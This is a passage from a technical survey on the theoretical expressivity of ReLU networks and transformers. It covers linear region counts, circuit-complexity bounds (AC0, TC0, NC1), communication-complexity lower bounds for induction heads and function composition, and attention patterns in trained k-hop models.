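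Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help optimisation more than it helps expressivity. The region counts don't establish this, because a trained network can have few linear pieces and still depend on its depth. For example, a tournament network for the maximum of 1,000 numbers computes a function with only 1,000 linear pieces, but replacing its ten hidden layers with two would require a width of at least about 125,000.

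One obvious reaction is to give the network its many pieces from the start. Milkert and colleagues set the initial weights so that each layer contributes a lopsided tent whose peak can move, which makes the number of pieces double with every layer. In a first phase of training, only the peaks and the scales of the tents change, so the pieces can't disappear. In a second phase, ordinary training adjusts all the weights. They tested this on smooth curves with one input, using five hidden layers of width four (20 neurons again), and trained 30 networks of each kind:

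| Mean squared error on $x^3$ | Best of 30 | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard initialisation | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.2\times10^{-2}$ |
| Tent initialisation, ordinary training only | $7.6\times10^{-7}$ | $3.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| Tent initialisation, both phases | $7.9\times10^{-8}$ | $5.3\times10^{-7}$ |

The averages for the standard networks are so bad because typically around half of them collapsed, with a whole layer switched off. Comparing the best runs is fairer, and the improvement there is about 270-fold. The squared error of a good piecewise linear fit to a smooth curve falls with the fourth power of the number of pieces, so four times as many well-placed pieces would give roughly this improvement. The middle row shows that starting with many pieces isn't enough for the full benefit, and that protecting them early in training improves the result by another factor of ten.

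Gradient descent has trouble creating pieces by itself because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change their number. If a neuron's weighted sum never crosses zero on the inputs of interest, nudging it slightly won't make it cross, and the gradient gives no indication that a crossing would be useful. (Other obstacles to learning have more to do with the target function than with the number of pieces.)

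The advantage did not carry over to image classification. Milkert and colleagues replaced the final dense layers of VGG-16 with a version built from their tents and retrained it on ImageNet. The new version was ahead early in training, but both versions ended with similar accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. Milkert and colleagues suggest that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries.

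More recent work has not overturned the 2019 findings. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still describes trained networks as typically falling short of the theoretical region bounds, though it cites measurements from 2018 and 2019. It also cites evidence that the number and size of the regions depend on the training options, and a 2022 analysis that found many regions in trained networks to be redundant because their linear functions are similar. Even the modest region counts in trained networks may therefore overstate how nonlinear the networks are.

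## Bounds for transformers from circuit complexity

Transformers read strings of discrete tokens, so counting linear pieces doesn't help much with them. They are limited because their number of layers stays fixed while the string grows. Complexity theorists had already studied the same kind of limit in logic circuits, and many impossibility results for transformers come from showing that a fixed-depth circuit can simulate the transformer.

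### Circuit families

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops that takes $n$ bits and returns one. (This is not the interpretability sense of "circuit".) The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A single circuit can only read inputs of one length, so solving a problem at all lengths takes a *circuit family*, which has one circuit $C_n$ for each $n$. The three classes that matter most for transformers all allow the size to grow polynomially with $n$:

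| Class | Gates | Depth | PARITY | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Fixed | No | No |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Yes | Yes |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Proportional to $\log n$ | Yes | Yes |

PARITY shows how the classes differ. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with one AND gate for each string that has an even number of ones and an OR gate that joins them all, but this takes $2^{n-1}$ AND gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that circuits of these gates with fixed depth and polynomial size cannot compute PARITY or MAJORITY. Majority gates with some constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1. One such test for every $k$ gives the exact number of ones, so about $2n$ gates in four levels are enough to compute PARITY. An NC1 circuit can compute PARITY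 by taking the XOR of neighbouring bits, then of neighbouring results, and so on for $\log_2 n$ rounds.

AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. MAJORITY proves that AC0 and TC0 are different. Nobody knows whether TC0 and NC1 are.

So far, the circuit for 10 bits need not be related to the circuit for 11. A family could even solve an undecidable problem, for instance if $C_n$ ignores its input and outputs 1 exactly when the $n$th computer program halts. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be *uniform*, which means one simple algorithm can construct $C_n$ from $n$. A common version limits the algorithm to $O(\log n)$ bits of working memory.

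### The three containments

The main results concern transformers with a fixed number of layers that answer at once, without writing intermediate tokens:

- Unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position, stays within AC0 at any precision. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved this.
- Soft attention with constant precision also stays within AC0, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.
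- Soft attention with logarithmic precision stays within TC0. This result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, and it holds for uniform circuits.

Logarithmic precision means that each number has $O(\log n)$ bits when the input has $n$ tokens. This is enough to store a position in the string, but not enough to store the whole string in one vector. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the two results for soft attention also hold for hard attention that averages over ties.

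### How a circuit imitates a transformer

The proof for logarithmic precision relies on lookup tables. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all, however complicated the function is. Each possible input has its own AND gate to detect it, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has three levels of gates and polynomial size.

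Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the whole vector at a position fits into $O(\log n)$ bits. For one transformer layer, their circuit does the following:

1. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, it looks up the unnormalised attention weight $\exp(s_{ij})$, which depends only on the two vectors.
2. For every $i$, it adds up these $n$ weights to get the denominator of the softmax.
3. For every pair, it looks up the value at $j$ multiplied by its normalised weight.
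4. For every $i$, it adds up the $n$ results.
5. For every $i$, it looks up the new vector, which depends on the outputs of the heads and the old vector. This covers the ReLU network and the residual connections.

Each of the three lookups takes three levels. If adding $n$ numbers takes $a$ levels, the whole layer takes $9+2a$. One more lookup at the start turns tokens and positions into vectors, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

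$$3+(9+2a)L.$$

The circuit handles all positions side by side, so a longer input makes it wider but not deeper.

Only the two additions need majority gates. These gates are necessary because a single head can compute MAJORITY, which no AC0 family can. If all scores are equal, the head averages its values, and if the value at each position is the input bit there, the average is above $\tfrac12$ exactly when the string has more ones than zeros. Threshold tests can add the $n$ numbers by counting the ones in each binary column, and a fixed number of further levels then combines the column totals.

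The proof only establishes how the depth and size of this circuit grow with $n$. The circuit can't explain how a model works, because a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, and a lookup table with that many entries could never exist.

A circuit can compute unique hard attention without any addition. It compares the scores of every pair of positions, finds the highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie, and copies that position's vector. Hao and colleagues show that lookup works here even if the transformer stores its numbers exactly. Each head copies only one vector, so after $k$ layers with $H$ heads, the vector at a position depends on the tokens at no more than $(H+1)^k$ positions. With two heads and three layers, that is 27 positions, and listing them with their tokens takes $O(\log n)$ bits. The exact scores matter only through their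 order. This argument fails for averaging, because an average can depend on any of the exponentially many subsets of positions.

A soft attention head with constant precision adds up $n$ numbers, but it can't keep an accurate total. Suppose the largest number it can store is 15. If it adds up ones, the total gets stuck at 15, so a total of 15 means only that there are at least 15 ones. An AC0 circuit can check this with one AND gate for each set of 15 positions, and there are fewer than $n^{15}$ such sets. Li and colleagues prove the general result for floating-point numbers with rounding after every addition. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) describes a related problem with the attention weights. On a long enough input, the weight $1/n$ rounds to zero, so a head with constant precision can't spread its attention evenly.

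In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) proved that soft-attention transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows polynomially with $n$ rather than logarithmically. The numbers are then too long for lookup, so he uses known TC0 circuits for multiplication, division and adding many numbers, and computes exponentials from their Taylor series. For averaging hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation, the result needs no rounding.

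### Tracking a state through many updates

Suppose someone shuffles five cups, and each input token specifies one move as one of the 120 permutations of five objects. The task is to find the final arrangement. We can do this in NC1 by composing neighbouring moves in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for $\log_2 n$ rounds. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also *NC1-complete*, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it.

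His proof turns logic gates into moves. Let $\alpha$ be the permutation $(1\,2\,3\,4\,5)$, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let $\beta$ be $(1\,3\,5\,4\,2)$. Represent one bit by $\alpha$ if it is 1 and by doing nothing if it is 0, and represent a second bit by $\beta$ in the same way. Then perform the first bit's move, the second bit's move, the inverse of the first and the inverse of the second. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel, and if both are 1, the result is $(1\,3\,2\,5\,4)$. This is an AND gate, and its output is another cycle through all five objects, so it can serve as the input to the next gate. NOT takes one extra move. A circuit of depth $d$ becomes a sequence of around $4^d$ moves, which is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ is proportional to $\log n$. The construction fails with four or fewer objects because repeating it eventually produces moves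 that do nothing.

So if TC0 circuits could compose permutations of five objects at every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. This means that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision cannot track the cups at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but this is unproven, and the bound depends on it. Chiang gives another example that depends on the same assumption. A transformer can check whether the brackets match in a formula such as $(0\land\lnot1)\lor(\lnot0\land1)$, but evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete.

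For constant precision, the result is unconditional. If a 1 in a bit string means "swap the first two cups" and a 0 means "do nothing", the cups end up where they started exactly when the number of ones is even. So tracking the cups would solve PARITY, which is outside AC0.

Some state tracking is easier. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once. As Chiang explains, every regular language is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, a class that extends AC0 with gates that count modulo a fixed number. Transformers with averaging hard attention and suitable position vectors can recognise all the regular languages in ACC0. These include PARITY, which is equivalent to tracking whether a lamp is on after many presses of a switch. The cups are hard to track because of the way their moves combine, so the number of states alone doesn't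 determine whether a task is hard.

The words "at every length" are essential. A transformer can compose moves in pairs just as an NC1 circuit does, with one round per layer. In the first layer, each position fetches the move one place back and composes it with its own. In later layers it fetches the combined moves from two places back, then four, then eight. Ten layers are enough for 1,024 moves, so the bound doesn't rule out a correct solution at that length. (A model that writes down the arrangement after each move can also go beyond the bound, since every written token gives it another pass through its layers.)

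TC0 also contains some fairly demanding problems, including division and multiplying $n$ numbers together. Researchers nearly always need an assumption to show that a task is outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations among the tasks that log-precision transformers can't do perfectly if uniform TC0 is different from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One exception that needs no such assumption is computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which is like the determinant without the minus signs. In their logic paper, Merrill and Sabharwal place the same transformers in a more strictly uniform version of TC0, which provably doesn't contain the permanent.

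### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a bound for several layers without assuming anything about circuit classes. It applies to decoders, where a mask stops each position from reading later ones. For each number of layers $L$, they define a task called $L$-sequential function composition. The prompt contains tables for the functions $z_L,\dots,z_1$, in that order, followed by a starting value $z_0$ and a query $(w_1,\dots,w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

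$$i_1=z_1(z_0),\quad i_2=z_2(w_1,i_1),\quad\dots,\quad i_L=z_L(w_{L-1},i_{L-1}).$$

Each table comes before the information that determines which entry to read, and the mask prevents positions in the table from attending to that later information.

Let the model have $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision. A decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve the task for a prompt of $n$ tokens if

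$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

as long as $L$ is no more than about $\log\log n$. One more layer makes the task easy, because a decoder with $L+1$ layers can solve it with a size that grows only like a power of $\log n$.

The cup-shuffling bound shows that no fixed number of layers is enough for a single task, but it assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Chen and colleagues make no such assumption, but their task changes with $L$, and their proof only works for decoders. Without the mask, about $\log L$ layers are enough for the same task. They also show that a comparable lower bound for transformers without a mask would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so their proof had to use the mask in some way.

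For two layers, the exponent in the size condition is $1/256$. A model with one head, one dimension and 16 bits has $Hdp=16$, so it satisfies the condition only if the prompt has at least $16^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{308}$. The theorem shows that an extra layer can make an enormous difference as $n$ grows, but its constants are far too weak to rule out any computation by an actual model.

### What these transformers can do

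Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0, but not all of them. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives an AC0 language that no such transformer recognises, although these transformers do recognise every regular language in AC0.

One reason for the gap is that attention compares $n^2$ pairs of positions per layer, whereas a circuit of polynomial size may have $n^3$ gates or more. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) remove this limit by adding polynomially many blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more positions to compute in. They also let the parameters depend on $n$, as long as a simple algorithm can construct them. Fixed-depth padded transformers then exactly match uniform AC0 with constant precision and uniform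 TC0 with logarithmic precision. These results hold whether attention is soft or averages over ties, and for any model width, provided that each position has enough bits to identify it. Without this padding, a model may compute considerably less.

The exact match between hard attention and the star-free languages, mentioned earlier, needs no padding. Strobl and colleagues report that it holds if each head copies from the rightmost of the highest-scoring positions, each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and there are no position vectors. We can define the star-free languages in first-order logic, or build them from single letters with union, concatenation and complement, but without an operator for repeating something any number of times.

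The name can be misleading, because some repetitive languages are star-free. For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on are the ones that start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb. Two layers can recognise them. In the first layer, all scores are equal, so each position copies the token just before it. A position is flagged if this token matches its own, or if it is the first position and its token is b. In the second layer, the last position attends to an earlier flagged position if there is one. The string is correct if no position, including the last, is flagged and the last token is b.

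The set of strings made up of an even number of a's is not star-free, so no transformer of this kind can recognise it. Adding periodic position vectors, which mark each position as odd or even, makes the task trivial. The vectors don't help with PARITY, where the ones can be anywhere, because PARITY is outside AC0.

### C-RASP and balanced brackets

Soft attention can count, and programming languages make it easier to see what it can do with this ability. Yang and Chiang introduced one called C-RASP in 2024 and proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer with soft attention. A program is a list of definitions that apply at every position $i$. It can count how many positions up to $i$ have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. This program recognises balanced brackets of one type:

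```
opens(i)      = number of j ≤ i where token j is "("
closes(i)     = number of j ≤ i where token j is ")"
negative(i)   = opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) = number of j ≤ i where negative(j)
accept(i)     = opens(i) = closes(i) and violations(i) = 0
```

The program accepts the string if `accept` is true at the last position. For the unbalanced string `())(`, it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
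|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| negative | no | no | yes | no |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the violation at position 3 makes the program reject the string.

To compile the program, we use one attention head for each count and give all positions up to the current one equal scores. Each head then outputs an average, so at position $i$ the head for `opens` outputs `opens(i)` divided by $i$. Dividing both counts by $i$ doesn't change which is larger, so the ReLU network in the same layer can compare the averages. The comparison gets harder on long inputs because the two averages may differ by only $1/i$. Layer normalisation can amplify such small differences, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of transformer constructions, includes this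 technique. Counting the violations requires the results of the comparison, so it takes a second layer.

Unique hard attention can't recognise this language. To prove this, Hao and colleagues put $n$ opening brackets before an arbitrary string of $n$ brackets and $n$ closing brackets after it. The resulting string is balanced exactly when the middle part has equally many opening and closing brackets. An AC0 circuit for balanced brackets could therefore test whether a bit string has as many ones as zeros, which no AC0 circuit can do.

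C-RASP leaves out much of what transformers can do. It has no operation for fetching the previous token or the token at a given position, although some extended versions can fetch tokens a fixed distance back. It also can't compute remainders, so it can't express PARITY. On strings of only ones, every count in a C-RASP program eventually either stays constant or grows linearly with the string's length. Comparisons between counts therefore eventually stop changing, and so does every true-or-false value in the program, but the correct answer for PARITY keeps alternating as the string gets longer. Transformers with averaging hard attention and suitable position vectors can represent PARITY, so C-RASP is only a lower bound on what transformers can do.

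### What this gives an interpreter

A circuit bound applies to the quantities inside a network as well as to its output. If we cut off a transformer after layer 10 and read a result from one position, we still have a transformer of fixed depth. So, unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer with logarithmic precision cannot store the exact arrangement of the five cups at every position for arbitrarily long inputs, even if it only uses the arrangement to answer an easy question. This rules out every algorithm that would compute the arrangement at all lengths, so we don't need to test them one by one. The model could still compose moves in pairs up to some length, memorise common sequences, or use a heuristic that is often wrong.

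Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any function computed by a log-precision transformer can be expressed as a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers ("for at least half of the positions"). They suggest this logic as a target language for programs extracted from transformers, and speculate that translating models into it could make them easier to interpret. But the theorem only guarantees a sentence that gives the same output as the transformer on every input. Many different sentences do this, so the theorem doesn't narrow down how the transformer computes the function.

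The same is true of C-RASP programs. A transformer that recognises balanced brackets might count violations by averaging over all positions, as in the program above. It might instead use its second layer to attend to the position where closing brackets are furthest ahead, and check whether they are ahead at all. Both methods take two layers and give the same answers, but the second layer spreads its attention evenly in the first method and concentrates it on a few positions in the other.

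## Bounds from communication: why one attention layer is not enough for some tasks

Circuit classes can't distinguish a one-layer transformer from a two-layer one, because both have fixed depth. To see what the second layer adds, we can measure how much information attention carries from one part of the input to another. We can do this with communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of the input.

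### Alice's bits and Bob's index

Suppose Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. Alice, who doesn't know $i$, sends Bob one message, and Bob then has to name her $i$th bit.

Alice can send all $k$ bits, and no shorter message always works. There are $2^k$ strings but only $2^{k-1}$ messages of $k-1$ bits, so she must send the same message for at least two strings. If Bob's number is a position where those two strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

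This is the INDEX problem, and it is hard only because Alice speaks first. If Bob could speak first, he could send $i$ in about $\log_2 k$ bits and Alice could reply with a single bit.

### The bound for one layer

The input to the induction-head task is a string of tokens. The output at each position is the token that immediately followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a "none" marker if the current token is new. For example, the last token of ACABDACDCA is A, and the most recent earlier A is followed by C, so the output at the last position is C.

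One layer of attention faces Alice's problem here, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their theorem concerns any one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task on all inputs of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$hmp=\Omega(n).$$

To prove this, we let Alice and Bob use such a transformer to solve INDEX. They build a string from the symbols 0, 1 and ?, in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits. Bob writes a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros everywhere else. The string ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third, the string is

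$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

with Alice's tokens in bold. The token after the earlier question mark is the bit Bob wants, so the transformer's output at the last position solves INDEX.

Bob can't run the transformer alone because he doesn't have Alice's tokens. But for each head, the last position receives a weighted average that splits into two parts. If $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and $v_j$ its value, the average is

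$$y=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{Alice}}e^{s_j}v_j+\sum_{j\in\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}v_j}{Z_A+Z_B},\qquad Z_A=\sum_{j\in\text{Alice}}e^{s_j},\quad Z_B=\sum_{j\in\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}.$$

Alice can compute her part of the attention sum without knowing Bob's tokens. In the first layer, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token, and she knows the query because the last token is always a question mark. She sends Bob the weighted average of her values, $\sum_{j\in\text{Alice}} e^{s_j}v_j/Z_A$, and the logarithm of her normaliser $Z_A$. Bob multiplies her average by $Z_A$, adds his own weighted sum, divides by the total normaliser, and runs the rest of the transformer.

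Alice's message contains $m+1$ numbers per head. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding each number to $3p$ bits of precision still lets Bob compute $y$ to $p$ bits, so the message has at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. INDEX requires at least $k=(n-1)/2$ bits, and therefore $hmp\ge(n-1)/(2C)$.

The proof puts no limit on what Bob does with $y$, so a bigger ReLU network after the attention can't make up for too few heads or dimensions. The proof also doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. A sufficiently wide layer can do the task, however. If $m=n$, each position can write its token into its own coordinate, and one head that averages over all positions then produces a single vector containing the entire string. A large enough ReLU network can look up the answer from that vector. This takes $hmp$ of order $n\log n$, so the bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

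### How two layers solve it

With two layers, one head in each is enough. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. In the second, every position searches for the latest position whose copied token matches its own token, and retrieves the token there. Yang and colleagues use ACABDACDCA as their example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
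| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Layer 1 copies | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Layer 2 attends to position | none | none | 2 | none | none | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Output | none | none | C | none | none | B | A | A | D | C |

At position 10 the current token is A. Positions 2, 4 and 7 hold a copied A, and 7 is the latest, so the output is the token at position 7.

Softmax can do this search if the score of position $j$ for position $i$ is

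$$s_{ij}=\lambda\,\bigl(2n\cdot[\text{copied token at }j=\text{token at }i]+j\bigr),$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Any match then beats any non-match, and a later match beats an earlier one by at least $\lambda$. With $\lambda=3\ln n$, all the other positions together get a weight of at most about $1/n^2$, which the following ReLU network can round away. A start token with a score of $1.5\,\lambda n$ wins only when nothing matches, and so produces "none".

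These scores are at most about $n\log n$, so $O(\log n)$ bits are enough to store them. The number of dimensions can stay constant because we can represent each token as a point on a circle, so that the dot product of two tokens is largest when they are equal. Larger weights make up for the small differences between dot products. The two-layer network therefore has $h=O(1)$, $m=O(1)$ and $p=O(\log n)$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. One layer needs a size proportional to $n$, which is exponentially larger.

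Alice's strategy fails for two layers because the first layer mixes her tokens with Bob's. The position that matters in the second layer is the one whose copied token is a question mark. Bob wrote that question mark, so Alice would need to hear from him before she could compute her scores, as in the version of INDEX where Bob speaks first.

### The mechanism came before the theorem

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in trained transformers in 2021. They found that in small two-layer, attention-only models, the layers seemed to work together mainly to create these heads. Olsson and colleagues followed with a larger study in 2022, and according to Sanford and colleagues, the two studies established that induction heads are common and important in language models. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues gave an explicit two-layer construction and had difficulty training one-layer models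 on the task where two-layer models succeeded. The lower bound came later, in August 2024.

So the theorem explains something people had already found, and it isn't evidence that such bounds can predict mechanisms. The explanation is also partial, because the layers of real models are wide enough that the bound rules out a one-layer solution only on very long inputs. On shorter inputs, a one-layer model could succeed only by some method like packing the string into one vector and leaving the search to the ReLU network, and training is presumably unlikely to find such a method.

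We also couldn't have predicted from the theorem which two-layer mechanism a network would learn. Another mechanism of about the same size works in the opposite order. In the first layer, each position finds the latest earlier occurrence of its own token and stores that position's number. In the second layer, it attends to the position after the stored one. For the last A in the example, the first layer finds position 6 and the second reads the C at position 7. The output is the same, but the first-layer head attends to an earlier copy of the current token instead of to the previous token, so we could tell the two mechanisms apart by their attention patterns.

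### Composing two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a similar bound for questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists everyone's mother (the function $g$) and everyone's profession (the function $f$), and the model has to compute $f(g(x))$. If each function has $n$ possible inputs and $n$ possible outputs, one layer fails whenever

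$$h(m+1)p<n\log_2 n.$$

The proof involves three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and wants the answer. Grace may tell Xavier anything, so he can learn $g(x)$. But Faye must send her message without knowing which entry of her table he will need. There are $n^n$ possible tables, so with fewer than $n\log_2 n$ bits, two tables must share a message. As with Alice, Faye's part of the attention average takes $m$ numbers and a normaliser per head, which gives the $m+1$.

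This theorem also gives a minimum error rate for a layer that is too small. If $R=n\log_2 n-h(m+1)p$ is the shortfall in bits, the layer is wrong with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ over random functions and queries. A layer with half the required capacity is therefore wrong at least one time in six. The induction-head bound, by contrast, only guarantees that the layer fails on some input.

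Peng and colleagues call composition an inherent weakness of the transformer architecture and suggest it as a cause of hallucinations. The theorem doesn't support that for models with more than one layer. If each token holds one complete table entry, the query can fetch $g(x)$ in the first layer and use it to find the right entry of $f$ in the second. If the entries are sentences, a model needs more layers to gather each one into a single position, but language models have dozens of layers. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models have the same weakness, but their evidence is a set of example failures that they describe as anecdotal.

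Many tasks need only one layer. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) considers prompts that list the nodes and edges of a graph. One layer with an embedding dimension of $O(\log n)$ can count the nodes or edges, find the degree of a node, or check whether a given edge exists. To decide whether the graph is connected, find a shortest path or detect a cycle, one layer needs $hm$ to grow almost in proportion to $n$. The question already identifies the relevant tokens in the easy tasks, whereas in the hard ones the next relevant edge depends on the edges followed so far.

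### Chains of k lookups

The $k$-hop task repeats the induction lookup $k$ times. In the string baebcabebdea, the last token is a, and the latest earlier a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The latest b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c. There is no earlier c, so three hops give "none".

The obvious method uses one layer to copy previous tokens and one more for each hop, which makes $k+1$ layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) found a much shallower one in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. After two layers, each position stores where one hop from it leads. In the third layer, each position attends to the position one hop away and copies the destination stored there, which is two hops from its own position. Each later layer doubles the number of hops again. One head per layer and a constant number of dimensions are enough.

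Their theorem gives the depth as $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$, which is right for this method when $k$ is a power of two. For other values, the printed proof covers too few hops in the step that combines jumps of different lengths, and the simplest repair takes one more layer. Three hops would then take four layers instead of three. Their trained three-layer model fits the corrected count, since its error rate is at most 1% for one and two hops and rises rapidly beyond that.

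The corresponding lower bound depends on a conjecture about distributed computing. In the Massively Parallel Computation model, many machines with little memory exchange messages in rounds. The *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* holds that such machines need on the order of $\log n$ rounds to tell a single cycle of $n$ nodes from two cycles of $n/2$ nodes each. Sanford and colleagues show that these machines can simulate one transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, using about one machine for each pair of positions. A shallow transformer for the $k$-hop task would therefore give a protocol faster than the conjecture allows. Assuming the conjecture, the depth must be $\Omega(\log k)$ if $k$ is even and grows like $n^\xi$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, and $hm$ is at most of order $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$.

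This leaves many questions open about a model of a given size. The constant in front of $\log k$ is unknown, so we can't use the result to determine whether 16 hops need six layers or could be done with five. The result also applies only when $k$ grows with the length of the string.

For recurrent networks, which read the string from left to right, the same paper proves a bound that doesn't rely on a conjecture. Such a network with $L$ layers of width $m$ needs either $L\ge k$ or $m=\Omega(n/k^6)$. Only the network's state passes from one part of the string to the next, so we can treat it as a message and apply known results on *pointer chasing*. In that problem, Alice and Bob each hold a function and have to apply the two functions alternately. Short messages are enough if they take enough turns, but with one turn fewer they need exponentially more bits.

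### Attention in trained k-hop models

Sanford and colleagues also trained small models on the $k$-hop task, with four heads per layer, strings of 100 tokens, an alphabet of four symbols and up to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops that a model could learn. They then looked at where the heads attended. For a six-layer model on one input with 16 hops, they compared one head from each layer with the positions that a given number of hops would reach:

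| Layer | Doubling construction attends to | Hops known afterwards | Trained head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | – | Previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 | 1 hop away |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 2 | 1 hop away |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 4 | 2 hops away |
| 5 | 4 hops away | 8 | 3 hops away |
| 6 | 8 hops away | 16 | 8 hops away |

Five of the six heads match the construction, even though nobody designed the network to do so. Sanford and colleagues think it highly likely that the model uses doubling, but call the experiment "not conclusive".

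Because of the exception in layer 5, the six heads in the table are not a complete mechanism by themselves. If heads only pass on the results of earlier hops, a position entering layer 5 has information about where at most four hops lead. Reading from three hops away extends this to seven, so the head in layer 6 could not find the position eight hops away. One of the other three heads in layer 5 may well supply the missing jump.

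The researchers also scored how closely each head's attention matched each number of hops, averaged over ten inputs. A score of 1 means the head always attends exactly that many hops away. On the four-hop task, a four-layer model fit the construction well, with heads that attended one hop away in layers 2 and 3 and two hops away in layer 4. On 16 hops, where this model got 61% of tokens wrong, no head after layer 2 clearly matched any number of hops. In the six-layer model, one head in the last layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away depending on $k$. The construction has no such head because it uses different weights for each $k$, while the trained model had to handle every $k$ with the same weights.

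These measurements show where the heads read from, but testing whether the output depends on what they read would take interventions. The models could also have used other strategies. Their embedding dimension was 128, more than the length of the string, so one vector could hold much of the input. Sanford and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why models with too few layers for doubling still had some success.

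### When more bits don't help

Communication bounds count bits, so a model with enough dimensions or precision can always satisfy them. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, September 2026) proves a bound that counts only heads. The bound applies to a single attention layer with no ReLU network, where the output is whichever of two linear readouts is larger.

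The case of one head and two bits is short enough to give in full. The difference between the readout for "0" and the readout for "1" is a fraction $s/d$. Its denominator $d$ is a sum of exponentials and therefore positive, so the sign of $s$ decides the answer. The numerator is a sum over positions, and each position contributes a number that depends only on its own bit, so $s(x_1,x_2)=c+a(x_1)+b(x_2)$. Hence

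$$s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0).$$

To compute XOR, the left side would have to be at least zero and the right side negative, so one head can't do it.

With $k$ heads, the difference is a sum of $k$ fractions. Multiplying by all the denominators leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a sum of products with $k$ factors each. Every factor depends on at most one bit, so with $k+1$ bits, every product misses at least one. If we add up the expression over all inputs, with a plus sign for an even number of ones and a minus sign for an odd number, each product cancels because flipping its missing bit changes only the sign in front of it. The total is therefore zero, but a layer that computed the parity of the bits would make it positive. So $k$ heads can't compute the parity of $k+1$ bits, whatever the dimension and precision.

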